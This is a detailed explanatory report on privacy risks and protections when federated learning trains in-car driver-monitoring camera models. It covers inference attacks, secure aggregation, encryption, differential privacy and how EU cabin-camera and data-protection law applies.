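The finished model is the easiest thing for an outsider to study because every customer with the car has a copy. How much it reveals depends partly on how many people trained it. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, a participant who saw only the combined models correctly judged whether a record had been used in training 89.0% of the time when there were two participants and 67.2% when there were five. A real fleet would have far more drivers, so each would have much less influence on the model.

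An attacker who copies the model's parameters out of the car can learn more than one who can only run the model. On a network trained on hospital records, an attacker who could see only the outputs was right 63.0% of the time, while one who could also compute gradients was right 68.3% of the time.

Software updates can also give an attacker evidence. Nasr and colleagues trained models on 60% of a dataset, continued training on the remaining 40%, and gave the attacker both versions. The attacker correctly identified which batch a record came from 58% to 64% of the time. Someone who saves the driver-monitoring software before and after each update could in principle do the same and learn roughly when a person joined the scheme, but accuracy that low would make this weak evidence about any one driver.

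An attacker also usually cannot make the model reproduce the faces it was trained on. Melis and colleagues explain that such attacks, called *model inversion*, produce a typical example of a label. For the label "drowsy", that would be a generic drowsy face that belongs to nobody. The exception is a model with one label per person, such as one that recognises the driver in order to adjust the seat, because a typical example of the label "Anna" looks like Anna. A carmaker that trains such a model on customers should treat its parameters as it would photographs of those customers.

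The personalised version of the model needs the most care. A model like those FedTOP produces is fitted very closely to one or two faces, with no other faces to dilute their influence. It never goes to the server, but a thief, a mechanic or the car's next owner could copy it. The carmaker should delete it when the car is sold, and a rental company should delete it after every customer.

### When the label is the secret

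Labels may be the easiest information to recover from an update, since the server can often estimate them from the gradient of the network's last layer. That would be harmless for most image datasets, but in driver monitoring the label is often the embarrassing part of the data.

*SecureDrive-FL* sorts images into ten activities: safe driving, texting or phoning with either hand, using the radio, drinking, reaching behind, doing hair or make-up, and talking to a passenger. If an update shows that 40 of a car's 1,000 images were labelled "texting, right hand", it reveals how the driver behaved. If the car deletes its images after each round, it also reveals that the behaviour occurred since the last round. This is the sort of derived data that GM sold to brokers, but here nobody designed it as a report and the driver has no way of seeing it.

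Automatic labelling makes the problem worse. If a car's software mistakes a driver's narrow eyes for sleepiness, the car will send updates based on false "drowsy" labels. The server has no images, so the operator can't check the labels and the driver can't prove them wrong.

A simple remedy worth testing is to have each car train on the same number of images for every label, for example 20 of each. The label counts reflected in its update would then be the same for a careful driver and a careless one. Balanced labels should also help accuracy. If a driver never texts, the car would have no images for the texting label, but it could fill the gap with footage of paid volunteers that the carmaker has stored in every car.

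## How much do secure aggregation, encryption and differential privacy add, and what do they cost?

With secure aggregation or homomorphic encryption, the server's operator learns only the combined result, not any single car's update. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that the result depends very little on any one image or driver. Secure aggregation has low enough overhead for a large fleet. The noise is a bigger drawback because it makes the model less accurate, but differential privacy is the only one of these protections that still works once the combined result is public.

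### Masks that cancel

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, designed a procedure for phones that would work the same way in cars. Suppose three cars need to add up their updates for one parameter without showing them to the server. Rounded to whole numbers, the updates are 3, 5 and 4. Each pair of cars agrees on a secret random number from 0 to 99, which one car adds to its update and the other subtracts. All the arithmetic wraps round at 100, as a clock wraps round at 12.

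| Car | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | + 41 (shared with B), + 17 (shared with C) | 61 |
| B | 5 | − 41 (shared with A), + 88 (shared with C) | 52 |
| C | 4 | − 17 (shared with A), − 88 (shared with B) | 99 |

The server adds 61, 52 and 99 to get 212, which wraps round to 12, the sum of 3, 5 and 4. It learns nothing else, because the random masks made car A equally likely to send any number from 0 to 99, whatever its update was. Each car can also multiply its update by its image count and send the count as one more masked number. The server can then work out the weighted average without seeing any car's image count.

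A network has millions of parameters, and each needs its own mask. To avoid exchanging millions of random numbers, each pair of cars agrees on one short key, and both cars expand it into the same list of masks. The server passes on the messages that set up the key but cannot use them.

Cars sometimes lose their connection, which would make the sum wrong. If C disconnects after A and B have sent their numbers, the server gets 61 + 52, or 13 after wrapping round, when the right answer is 8. The extra 5 comes from the masks that A and B shared with C. To let the server remove these masks, each car splits its secret key into pieces beforehand and gives one to every other car. Any large enough set of pieces rebuilds the key, and a smaller set reveals nothing about it. For example, to split the number 7 so that any two of three cars can recover it, a car picks a line that starts at 7, such as y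 = 7 + 3x, and hands out the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret.

Rebuilding C's masks would expose C's update if it was only slow and arrived a moment later. Every car therefore adds a private mask and splits that into pieces too. The other cars release the pieces of a car's private mask if it stayed connected, or the pieces of its key if it dropped out, but never both. In the stronger version of the procedure, the cars also sign the list of those still connected, so the server can't tell half of them that C stayed and the other half that it left.

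Secure aggregation adds a small amount of communication. With 1,024 participants and about a million 16-bit numbers each, a participant sent 1.73 times as much data as without protection. With 16,384 participants and about 17 million numbers each, it sent 1.98 times as much. At those rates, a participant training the compact network of 2.2 million parameters would send about 8 MB per round, slightly less than the same update in ordinary 32-bit form without masking.

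Secure aggregation also prevents the server from discarding a bad update, because it hides individual updates. Some of the best defences against cars that send sabotaged updates conflict with it because they compare the updates with one another.

*Analysis of Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Open-Source Federated Learning Frameworks* (2022) tested two open-source libraries on driver-monitoring data. Secure aggregation took about as long as plain averaging, with similar accuracy and usually similar network traffic. But neither library could handle participants dropping out, so the paper recommended them only for groups of companies with reliable computers, not for individual cars or phones.

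### What the sum still reveals

With secure aggregation, an honest-but-curious server operator sees only the combined update, which is roughly what a participating car already sees. The operator can no longer read one car's labels from its update or watch for a new driver in it. How much the operator can still learn depends on the size of the group. The property inference attack by Melis and colleagues faded beyond about a dozen participants, so a car should refuse to take part in a small group. Pasquini and colleagues showed that a malicious server can get around secure aggregation by sending different models to different cars, whatever the number of users.

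Even when the server is honest, the sum it computes can reveal information about an individual driver. In *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) tested whether a server given two candidate updates could tell from the sum alone which one a participant had sent. The groups had 60 to 90 participants, and the models were tiny, with 210 parameters for census records and 7,850 for handwritten digits. On the census records, the server's error rate could be as low as 0.5% whichever update had been sent. Increasing the group from 60 to 90 participants barely improved privacy.

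This happens because each parameter gives the server a little more evidence. Suppose the other cars' updates vary so much that the two candidates differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation in any one parameter. One parameter alone is then almost useless. But if the model has 10,000 parameters that vary independently, the combined difference is 0.1 × √10,000, or 10 standard deviations, and the server would almost never pick the wrong candidate.

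Ngo and colleagues showed more generally that the two updates easiest to tell apart are separated by at least 2√(d/n) standard deviations, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of other participants. With 2.2 million parameters and 10,000 cars, that minimum is about 30. Reducing it to 1 would take 8.8 million cars. Splitting the model into smaller pieces doesn't help, because the server can combine what it learns from each piece.

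These results describe the worst case, and the attack would be much harder for a real operator. The server needs two exact candidate updates. To produce them, it would need the driver's actual images and would have to guess the random order in which the car trained on them. The researchers also picked the most distinguishable pair from up to 5,000 simulated updates. The results show that secure aggregation comes with no guarantee about what the sum reveals, but they don't show that an operator could routinely pick one driver out of a group of 10,000. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) tried to measure the same leak as a quantity of information, but Ngo and colleagues object that nobody can compute the limit it derived.

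An operator can also compare sums from different rounds. If a car takes part in only some rounds, the differences between the sums reveal information about that car. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz describe such an attack in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023). They found that working out a few summary features of one participant's update gave more accurate membership inference than trying to recover the whole update.

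### Adding numbers without decrypting them

Homomorphic encryption achieves the same result as secure aggregation by a different method. Each car encrypts its update, the server adds the encrypted updates, and someone with the secret key decrypts only the total.

A simplified example shows how a server can add encrypted numbers. If each number is encoded as 2 raised to that number, 3 becomes 8 and 5 becomes 32. The server multiplies 8 by 32 to get 256, which is 2 to the power of 8, and 8 is the sum of 3 and 5. Anyone can reverse this encoding, so real schemes mix in randomness and make the calculation infeasible to reverse without the key.

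The protection depends on who has that key.

- If the server has it, the operator can decrypt each car's update, and the encryption protects only against outsiders.
- If all the cars have the same key, the server alone can read nothing. But anyone who controls the server and extracts the key from a single car can read every update from the whole fleet.
- If the cars each hold a piece of the key, a large group of them must cooperate to decrypt anything. This is safer, but it brings back the problem of cars dropping out.

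In one part of the FATE library, which the 2022 study tested, a single computer hands out the keys and also combines the encrypted gradients, so participants must trust it completely. A carmaker is in a similar position because it writes the software that stores the key in each car. Homomorphic encryption therefore protects drivers better from a cloud company running the server than from the carmaker.

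Homomorphic encryption also takes more computing time and bandwidth than masking. In the 2022 study, fitting a simple linear model for two participants took almost 8 hours and produced 11 GB of traffic. Modern schemes such as CKKS encrypt thousands of numbers at once, but with the settings in *SecureDrive-FL*, each number still grows from 4 bytes to roughly 70. A car that encrypted all 2.2 million parameters would upload about 150 MB per round instead of 8.8 MB.

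And once somebody decrypts the total, it is the same total that secure aggregation produces, with the same leaks.

### Clip, add noise and keep count

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the result, including people who only ever see the finished model. A training method satisfies it if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and for any set of possible results S,

Pr[result in S with the record] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result in S without it] + δ

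and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely the record can make any result. If ε is 0, the record makes no difference. If ε is 1, it can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. Delta (δ) allows a small chance of breaking that limit, and it has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of people. A careless method that published one car's images in every 100,000 would satisfy a δ of 0.00001, and with a million cars it would expose about ten households.

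The usual way to train a network with this guarantee changes each training step.

1. The car computes a separate gradient for each image in the batch.
2. It shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a fixed limit, C. If C is 1.2, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.72, 0.96).
3. It adds the shortened gradients together and adds random noise to every entry. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is a setting called the noise multiplier.
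4. It divides by the batch size and takes a training step as usual.

Clipping limits the influence of any one image, and the noise is large enough to hide any influence within that limit. Clipping most reduces the influence of images with large gradients, such as those behind false alarms, so some of the accuracy loss affects important cases like these. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) found a similar imbalance in software that predicts high blood pressure, where noise worsened the results for one label more than for the other. In a drowsiness detector, the loss might mainly affect the rarer label, "drowsy".

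With C at 1.2, a noise multiplier of 1.21 and a batch of 32, every entry of the averaged gradient gets noise with a standard deviation of about 0.045. Over 2.2 million parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 67, while the averaged gradient can't be longer than 1.2. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and largely cancels over time, while the gradients keep pointing roughly the same way. The length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so if the car freezes most of the network and trains only 10,000 parameters, the noise length falls from 67 to about 4.5.

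Each training step uses some of the privacy budget, so the total has to be tracked. Adding up the epsilons gives a valid bound but overestimates the privacy loss. With better accounting, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps use about twice as much of the budget.

Mistakes in the counting can be subtle. Daly and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-round training run that releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. Their system lets the run restart from rounds 200 to 205 but no earlier. Restarting earlier would release the model from round 200 a second time with different noise, and anyone who compared the two versions could cancel some of the noise.

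The privacy budget also has to cover later models. If a carmaker retrained its software four times a year on the same customers' cars with an epsilon of 1 each time, the total by simple addition would be 40 after ten years.

### The limit on an attacker

Differential privacy limits membership inference. Whatever method an attacker uses, the share of members they correctly identify can't exceed e^ε times the share of non-members they wrongly label as members, plus δ. Ngo and colleagues use this limit in reverse, measuring how well an attack works to show that a system's ε must be large. The table applies the limit to an attacker who wrongly labels 0.1% of non-members as members, and it leaves out δ because δ is tiny.

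| Epsilon | Largest share of members the attacker can find |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 7 or more | No limit |

Differential privacy limits the share of training images an attack can identify at a given rate of false accusations, and a smaller epsilon sets a lower limit. If an attack wrongly flags 0.1% of the images that were not used in training, an epsilon of 1 leaves it hardly better than guessing. An epsilon of 4 is weaker, but it would still rule out the result of the likelihood-ratio attack by Carlini and colleagues, which found 8.4% of the training images in one dataset at that rate. From an epsilon of about 6.9 upwards, the limit passes 100% and no longer restricts the attack. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* reports that guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, treats an epsilon of up to 1 as strong.

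When epsilon is large, differential privacy gives no meaningful guarantee, but an attack may still fail. The guarantee is defined against an attacker who knows everything except whether one particular record was included, and real attackers know much less. Evidence about the actual risk therefore has to come from testing attacks, and the results are uncertain.

### One image or one driver

The definition protects one record, so the strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as a record. The training steps above clip the gradient of each image, so they protect one image. This gives little protection to a driver whose face is in all of a car's 1,000 images. In the simplest form of the guarantee, where δ is 0, an epsilon of 1 for one image becomes an epsilon of 1,000 for all of them together.

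To protect a driver, the scheme has to treat everything from one car as a single record. Each car trains as usual and limits its whole update to a fixed length, and the scheme adds enough noise to hide an entire update. This protects everyone who drives the car, but someone who drives two participating cars gets only about half the protection, because both cars' updates depend on that person.

If the server adds the noise, drivers have to trust its operator with their unprotected updates. If each car adds enough noise to protect itself, drivers don't need to trust the server. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) notes that Google, Apple and Microsoft collect usage statistics this way. But each car's noise adds to the total, so with 10,000 cars the sum contains 100 times as much noise as the server would have needed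 to add.

With secure aggregation, each car adds only a hundredth of the noise that its own protection would require. The masks hide the individual updates, which are poorly protected on their own, and the noise from all 10,000 cars adds up to the right amount in the total. Google's older system for training keyboard models combined secure aggregation and differential privacy in this way. The method assumes that the cars do add their noise. If half of them dropped out, or were fakes run by the operator, the total would contain too little noise.

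### SecureDrive-FL

The fullest test of these protections on images of drivers is *SecureDrive-FL* (August 2026), by researchers at the University of Stuttgart and Eindhoven University of Technology. They combined two public datasets, State Farm and AUC Distracted Driver, into more than 50,000 images of ten activities. Six simulated cars, each with images of three to five drivers, trained a small network of about 2.2 million parameters for 120 rounds with a batch size of 32. The researchers ran each version three times.

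The system adds noise during training and then encrypts part of each update. A car encrypts only the entries at least as large as the noise's standard deviation, about 1.45, and sends the smaller ones unencrypted, along with a list showing which entries are encrypted.

| Version | Accuracy | Running time in seconds | Peak memory in MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain federated averaging | 93.8% | 379 | 655 |
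| Noise only | 80.0% | 8,848 | 876 |
| Selective encryption only | 95.8% | 1,254 | 2,120 |
| Full encryption only | 95.8% | 1,238 | 1,877 |
| Noise and selective encryption | 82.2% | 9,588 | 1,987 |

Noise caused most of the added errors. The error rate rose from about one image in 16 to one in five, which would be a serious problem for a safety system. Training with noise also took 23 times as long, largely because the computer has to calculate a separate gradient for each image instead of one for the batch. Even so, a round averaged only 74 seconds for all six simulated cars on one large computer, and a parked car has plenty of time. The two percentage points that encryption seems to add to the error rate are probably due to chance, since encryption doesn't change what the cars learn.

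This loss of accuracy came with little guaranteed privacy against the server. The researchers set epsilon to 4 for each round and calculate a total of about 48.9 after 120 rounds. The guarantee would meaningfully limit what an attacker could learn from one round's update. But the server sees all 120, and e^48.9 is more than a billion trillion, so the guarantee sets no limit on membership inference at any false-positive rate that could be measured. It also covers single images rather than all of a driver's images. The noise would probably still make it hard to reconstruct a face, but the researchers didn't attempt a reconstruction.

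The selective encryption has problems too.

- The car chooses which entries to encrypt after adding the noise. The noise is typically more than 50 times as large as the gradient, so chance decides nearly every choice, and the encrypted entries are not the sensitive ones.
- As published, the procedure also multiplies the update by the step size before comparing it with 1.45. With a step size of 0.01, almost nothing would be large enough to encrypt.
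- Every car holds a key that decrypts the fleet's totals. The design doesn't address what happens if someone takes the key from one car and gets access to the server's records.
- The server is supposed to check that the encrypted totals decrypt properly, although the design gives it no key to decrypt them with.

Since full encryption was slightly faster than selective encryption and used less memory, a carmaker might as well encrypt everything.

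The researchers also measured accuracy when someone on the network tampers with the updates, and when two of the six cars send sabotaged ones. With noise and encryption together, accuracy was 78.2% in the first case and 73.6% in the second. Trimmed averaging, which discards the most extreme values for each parameter and uses neither noise nor encryption, scored 95.2% and 91.4%. Neither test involves reconstruction or membership inference, so the paper is much better evidence of the protections' drawbacks than of their privacy benefits.

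### Noise costs less in a crowd

Six cars is close to the worst case for differential privacy. The noise needed to hide one car is the same whether six or 10,000 cars take part, but the server divides it by the number of cars when it averages. Much stricter privacy limits are therefore practical in a large fleet.

In *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) tested differential privacy at Apple in simulations of a model that chooses which app should answer a request to a voice assistant. They assumed one example per user, so protecting each example also protected the person it came from. With an epsilon of 2, a δ of one in a million and 10,000 devices per round, the model scored 85.2%, against 85.6% for ordinary pooled training. With 1,000 devices per round it scored 83%, although that run also used a tenth as much data. When they started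 from a trained model, updating only its top layer worked better than updating all of it.

Choosing an app is a simpler problem than interpreting a face, and a camera network would have a less favorable ratio of parameters to participants. Still, a carmaker with a million cars on the road would have enough participants. Freezing the lower layers would further reduce the noise and make reconstruction harder. This combination looks like the best chance of a driver-level epsilon near 1 or 2 with tolerable accuracy, but none of the driver-monitoring studies has tried it.

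Google already offers differential privacy guarantees in a product, its Gboard keyboard. It counts the privacy budget per device, not per typed sentence. In the older system, a phone could contribute only once in a set period, such as 144 hours, and engineers had to work out afterwards how often any one phone could have taken part. The newer system collects the encrypted data before training starts, so each phone's data can be used equally often and at the widest possible intervals. Google reports that the models now train faster and are more accurate with smaller budgets. Outsiders can also check that the published program adds the noise. Carmakers have published nothing comparable about their cameras.

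### Cheaper defences

Some defenses against reconstruction have smaller drawbacks than differential privacy. Larger batches, more local steps and frozen layers all help against an honest-but-curious server, with little or no downside. However, none of them provides a privacy guarantee, and a malicious server can undo much of the benefit of large batches.

Other defences alter the update before the car sends it. In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, Ren and Zhang (2026) compared several of them with their own method, NODE, against five reconstruction attacks. The conditions favoured the attacker, with three participants, batches of 16 small pictures, one local step, and a network whose smooth activation function makes reconstruction easier. The table gives the similarity score (SSIM) between the original and reconstructed pictures, where 1 means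 identical. CI-Net, which searches with the help of a large image-generating network, was the strongest attack against an undefended model.

| Defence | Accuracy | Similarity, CI-Net attack | Similarity, average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Pruning: send only the largest tenth of the entries | 89.7% | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Light noise | 87.1% | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Heavier noise | 85.1% | 0.29 | 0.17 |
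| Soteria: hide selected entries of the last layer | 89.2% | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| NODE, strongest setting | 89.3% | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Pruning held three older attacks to scores below 0.04, but CI-Net still recovered most of the picture. A carmaker that tested only the older attacks would have concluded that its drivers were safe. Light noise has the worst trade-off in the table, lowering accuracy by four points while giving almost no protection against CI-Net. Results also vary with the type of picture. On chest X-rays, Soteria gave no protection against CI-Net, which scored 0.96 compared with 0.95 for no defence.

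Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *CENSOR* that attackers can also adapt to clipping and pruning. An attacker can estimate the clipping limit from the length of each layer's gradient and the amount of pruning from the number of zeros, then allow for both in the search for the original image. In their own defence, the car tries several random directions at right angles to its true gradient and sends the one that lowers the model's error most, so the update does not resemble the gradient it replaces.

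CENSOR moves the model at right angles to the gradient, and Ren and Zhang prove that such a step can't reduce the error if the error surface is shaped like a simple bowl. Neural networks have more complicated surfaces, so some of these steps may help by chance. Ren and Zhang also report a mistake in CENSOR's defence function that left part of the true gradient in the update, and they say that correcting it might make training fail. They are promoting a rival method, so an independent check would be useful, but CENSOR is a poor choice for a car until someone does one.

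NODE keeps the true gradient but hides it by adding noise at right angles to it. At the strongest setting, the noise is about ten times as long as the gradient. The noise shrinks as the gradients shrink, so it does less harm late in training than ordinary fixed-size noise, and the accuracy in the table reflects that.

Ren and Zhang argue that NODE has the same privacy budget as ordinary noise, provided that no image's gradient is much longer than the average gradient. That condition is doubtful for a driver-monitoring model, which handles most frames well and a few very badly. A more basic problem is that, at the strongest setting, the update is always exactly ten times as long as the true gradient and at the same angle to it. An operator who suspects that a car trained on a particular batch can compute that batch's gradient and check whether the update has the expected length and angle.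 If it does, the guess is almost certainly right. Differential privacy forbids this, because it doesn't allow a result that is possible with one record and impossible without it.

So NODE may work well against an operator who wants to see a driver's face but do nothing to stop one who already has the pictures from confirming that the car trained on them. Of the methods that change the update, only clipping it and adding noise, with the privacy loss properly accounted for, limits both attacks.

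## Does federated learning satisfy the laws on cabin cameras?

In the EU, federated learning probably does not satisfy the law if the mandatory warning system does the training itself. A carmaker could encrypt every update, add plenty of noise and still break the rules, because the rules limit how long the system keeps data, what it uses the data for and who can access it. A separate program that reads the same camera with the driver's consent is more likely to comply. No court is known to have ruled on either arrangement.

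### The closed-loop rule

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires new vehicles to have safety systems, including ones that warn of drowsiness and distraction. The drowsiness rules have applied since 6 July 2022. The distraction rules have applied to newly approved vehicle designs since 7 July 2024 and to all new vehicles since 7 July 2026. The EEA Joint Committee (2025) added the detailed distraction rules to the EEA Agreement, which extends much EU law to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

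Article 6(3) of the regulation sets three conditions for both warning systems.

1. They may continuously record or keep only what they need for the purposes the data serve within the "closed-loop system".
2. Third parties may not have access to the data at any time.
3. The system must delete the data immediately after processing.

The regulation does not define "closed-loop system". In engineering, a closed loop is one in which a system's output affects its own input, as when a thermostat turns on the heating and changes the temperature it measures. In driver monitoring, the camera detects the driver looking away, the car chimes, and the camera detects the driver looking back, all without a distant server.

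A carmaker could reply that some data can leave a closed loop, as the rules on event data recorders allow. These recorders save speed, braking and similar data around a crash. The same article requires them to operate as a closed loop but lets national authorities obtain their data for accident research. However, the lawmakers wrote that exception into the article and also required the recorder's data to be anonymous. They wrote no exception for the warning systems, which suggests that they did not want one.

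The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), which set the technical requirements for distraction warning, let the system continuously record and retain only the data it needs "to function and operate within a closed-loop system". *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets the same condition for drowsiness warning. It recommends detecting drowsiness from steering and lane position and treats measurements of the driver's body as an optional extra, so the drowsiness rules do not require a camera.

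### Keeping images until the car can train

In the driver-monitoring studies, each simulated car stores a set of images and trains on it several times. A real car would also have to wait for the server to choose it, which took weeks for many phones in Google's older system. Storing images for this long is hard to reconcile with immediate deletion.

If the deadline for deletion started only when training ended, a company could put off deletion for as long as it could think of another use for the images, and the requirement to delete them "immediately" would mean nothing. A carmaker might argue for this reading on the grounds that training is itself processing, and the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, does define processing broadly enough to include both storing images and training on them.

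Engineers may have a better answer, because a car can learn from an image without keeping it. The car can compute the image's gradient as soon as the warning software has finished with the frame, add the gradient to a running total and delete the image. For a network of 2.2 million parameters, the total takes up 8.8 MB however many images go into it. If the car used one frame a minute, it could collect 32 gradients in about half an hour of driving, take a training step and start a new total, so a thousand images would give 31 steps.

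This design has drawbacks. The car can use each image only once, while the studies typically made five or ten passes. It has to compute gradients while its processor is also running the warning system. The label has to be ready at once, so it can't depend on whether the driver later dismisses the alarm. The car would also take about 31 local steps instead of the roughly 160 that five passes would give, and images are easier to reconstruct from an update with fewer steps. Obeying the deletion rule could therefore weaken the driver's protection against the server operator. None of the driver-monitoring studies described earlier trained this way.

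### Is improving the software part of the purpose?

The carmaker's best argument comes from the annexes to the *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 13 July 2023, which require the system to minimise false alarms "under real driving conditions". Learning from customers is an obvious way to meet that requirement. The regulation's main text also describes the technology as relatively immature and leaves room for further innovation. The European Commission plans to adopt further requirements by July 2027. They may cover repeated short glances and drivers who are looking at the road but thinking about something else, and carmakers will want data on both.

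The approval test gives manufacturers another reason to want customers' images, because a system can pass it and still needlessly warn drivers who wear glasses. An authority can run its spot check with a single test driver, who has no glasses, hat, mask or facial hair unless the manufacturer chooses otherwise.

On the other side, the annexes limit the system to data it needs to *function*, and the system in a customer's car can warn that customer without sending anything to a server. Training mainly benefits later versions of the software and other drivers. The approval test is also easy enough that a carmaker doesn't need its customers' faces to pass it. For drowsiness, the Commission expects manufacturers to validate their systems with at least ten human participants, but it does not expect those participants to be customers.

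Adaptation inside the car has more support in the rules. They allow a distraction-warning system to adapt its warnings to previous events and to the driver's behaviour, and a drowsiness system to calibrate itself to the driver during a learning phase. Personalisation, which sends nothing out of the car, therefore probably fits the purpose, provided that the car does not store the images.

The legal argument against using cabin-camera data for federated training looks stronger than the argument for it. It is also the hardest objection to resolve through engineering, because encryption and noise change the information the server receives but not the reason for collecting the data.

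### Does an update give third parties access?

Under the GDPR, the company that decides why and how to use personal data is the *controller*, and a firm that handles the data on its behalf is a *processor*. Neither is a *third party*. If Article 6(3) uses the term in the same way, a carmaker that receives updates from its own cars is not a third party, nor is a cloud company it hires, but an insurer or a data broker would be.

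The weakness of this argument is that it would also let the carmaker collect the cabin images themselves without breaking the third-party condition. By contrast, Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitaler Aufpasser*, a July 2026 article by the German news agency dpa, states that sending data to the cloud, the carmaker, insurers or authorities is illegal. That is a journalist's interpretation and goes further than the wording of the third-party condition, but it is close to what most people would understand by a closed loop.

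A carmaker could also argue that an update is a list of parameter changes, not the data that the system collected. The strength of this argument depends on what someone can infer from the update. A server can often estimate how many of a car's images were labeled "eyes closed" or "texting", the sort of information the rule is meant to keep in the car. Secure aggregation strengthens the carmaker's argument, and differential privacy strengthens it further. But the warning system would still send something out of the car for a purpose other than warning the driver.

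### Identifying the driver

The annexes expressly allow a distraction-warning system to use cameras but forbid it from identifying the people in the car. The system must work without biometric personal data, which the annexes define as the result of technical processing that allows or confirms a person's unique identification.

Federated training of a gaze model should pass this test because no part of the training is designed to recognise anyone. A server operator might recognise a driver from the updates, as Melis and colleagues did with photographs, but the operator, not the warning system, would then be identifying the driver.

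Personalisation is harder in a shared car. If a couple have one personalised model each, the car has to know which of them is driving, and it can't use face recognition to find out. It could choose the model from the key or the seat setting, which are not biometric. But the annexes also forbid "the identification of the person by the ADDW system" (advanced driver distraction warning). On a cautious reading, this could cover keys too.

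### What officials have said

The European Commission's *ADDW Q&A* (February 2025) answers questions about how to apply the distraction rules. This guidance helps manufacturers plan, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of Article 6(3).

In Germany, a spokesman for the federal data-protection commissioner told dpa in July 2026 that the law meets data-protection requirements because the system may not pass data to third parties and must delete it directly after processing. He did not vouch for any carmaker's compliance. Federated training weakens both reasons, so a carmaker can't assume his approval covers it.

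The spokesman also said that the data-protection authorities of the German states can check compliance and take coercive measures over serious breaches, and that the KBA, the federal motor transport authority, can spot-check vehicle types and order recalls. A recall of every car with the offending software might deter a carmaker more than a fine.

Regular vehicle inspections will help less. The annexes require that inspectors can check the software's integrity electronically, where the vehicle allows it. Such a check could expose tampered software, but not a training function that the carmaker built in.

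### A second program on the same camera

Article 6(3) regulates the warning systems, not the camera. The annexes make the same distinction by letting the warning system use data from cameras fitted in the vehicle. A carmaker can therefore argue that a second program may use the same camera for a different purpose. Companies already combine driver monitoring with functions that the mandatory system is not allowed to perform. Biometric Update's *New EU vehicle safety rules create tailwind for biometric driver monitoring* describes Mettis AI, a Spanish start-up that uses facial recognition to link driving data to the right person in a fleet.

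To be separate in more than name, the second program needs its own storage and its own switch, off by default. The warnings must work just as well for a driver who refuses. The program should also use no data from the warning system, which is difficult because carmakers most want the images behind false alarms, and the record of an alarm is data from inside the closed loop. The training program could instead run its own copy of the network on the camera feed and pick out frames where that copy has low confidence. This roughly doubles the computing needed for each frame the copy analyses.

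A regulator might still object that the second program exists only to avoid Article 6(3), because the camera, the frames and the aim of better warnings are all the same. The carmaker could not answer this by relying on the driver's consent alone, since Article 6(3) contains no exception for consent. Consent helps only if the training really takes place outside the warning system.

Consent also has to come from the person being filmed. Under the GDPR it must be specific, informed and freely given, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The owner can't consent for a spouse or friend who borrows the car, and a lorry driver may not feel free to refuse an employer. The ban on identifying drivers makes consent harder to verify, since the training program can't use the warning system to check whether the person at the wheel is the one who agreed. The car could ask for consent at the start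 of each journey, or train only when a consenting driver has signed in with a phone or personal key. Cropping the image to the driver's face before training would keep passengers out of the training data.

The carmaker would then put the improved model back into the warning system. Article 6(3) doesn't restrict software coming into the car, but the carmaker would have to check whether the new model still matches what the authority approved.

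### When is an update personal data?

The GDPR applies to any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, regulators consider every means of identification that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time required and the available technology.

Training on cabin images in the car is processing of personal data, whatever the model update reveals, because the images show a face. The carmaker decides why and how the training happens, so it is likely to be the controller even though it never sees the images. The Court of Justice has held that organisations can share responsibility for personal data without each having access to them. Keeping the images in the car is a good safeguard, but the law still applies to the carmaker, which needs a legal basis for the training and has to tell drivers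 about it.

The server's connection log is the easiest item to classify as personal data, because a record that a particular car took part in training at a particular time relates to its owner or driver. A model update stored under the same car's identifier is probably personal data too, because it contains some information about how that car's drivers behaved.

The law is harder to apply to an update or a model with no identifier attached. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous in its *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model or obtain such data by querying it. Regulators have to judge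 each case separately, and the evidence they should look for includes the results of tests of the model's resistance to membership inference, model inversion and reconstruction attacks.

The opinion concerns models, but its reasoning also applies to updates. A car's update is the difference between the model before and after training on one household's data. The server operator has both the update and the starting model, usually knows which car sent the update, and may be able to get photographs of the owner. Reconstructing images from realistic updates is unreliable, but anonymity requires the likelihood of reconstruction to be insignificant, and none of the attack studies used cabin images. A carmaker that wants to call individual updates anonymous would have to test reconstruction on cabin images itself.

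A model trained on a hundred thousand cars has a much better claim to be anonymous than a personalised model, which has almost none. The claim is strongest if the carmaker used differential privacy with a small epsilon for each driver. The sum that secure aggregation produces falls in between, and its claim depends on the size of the group and how often the same cars take part.

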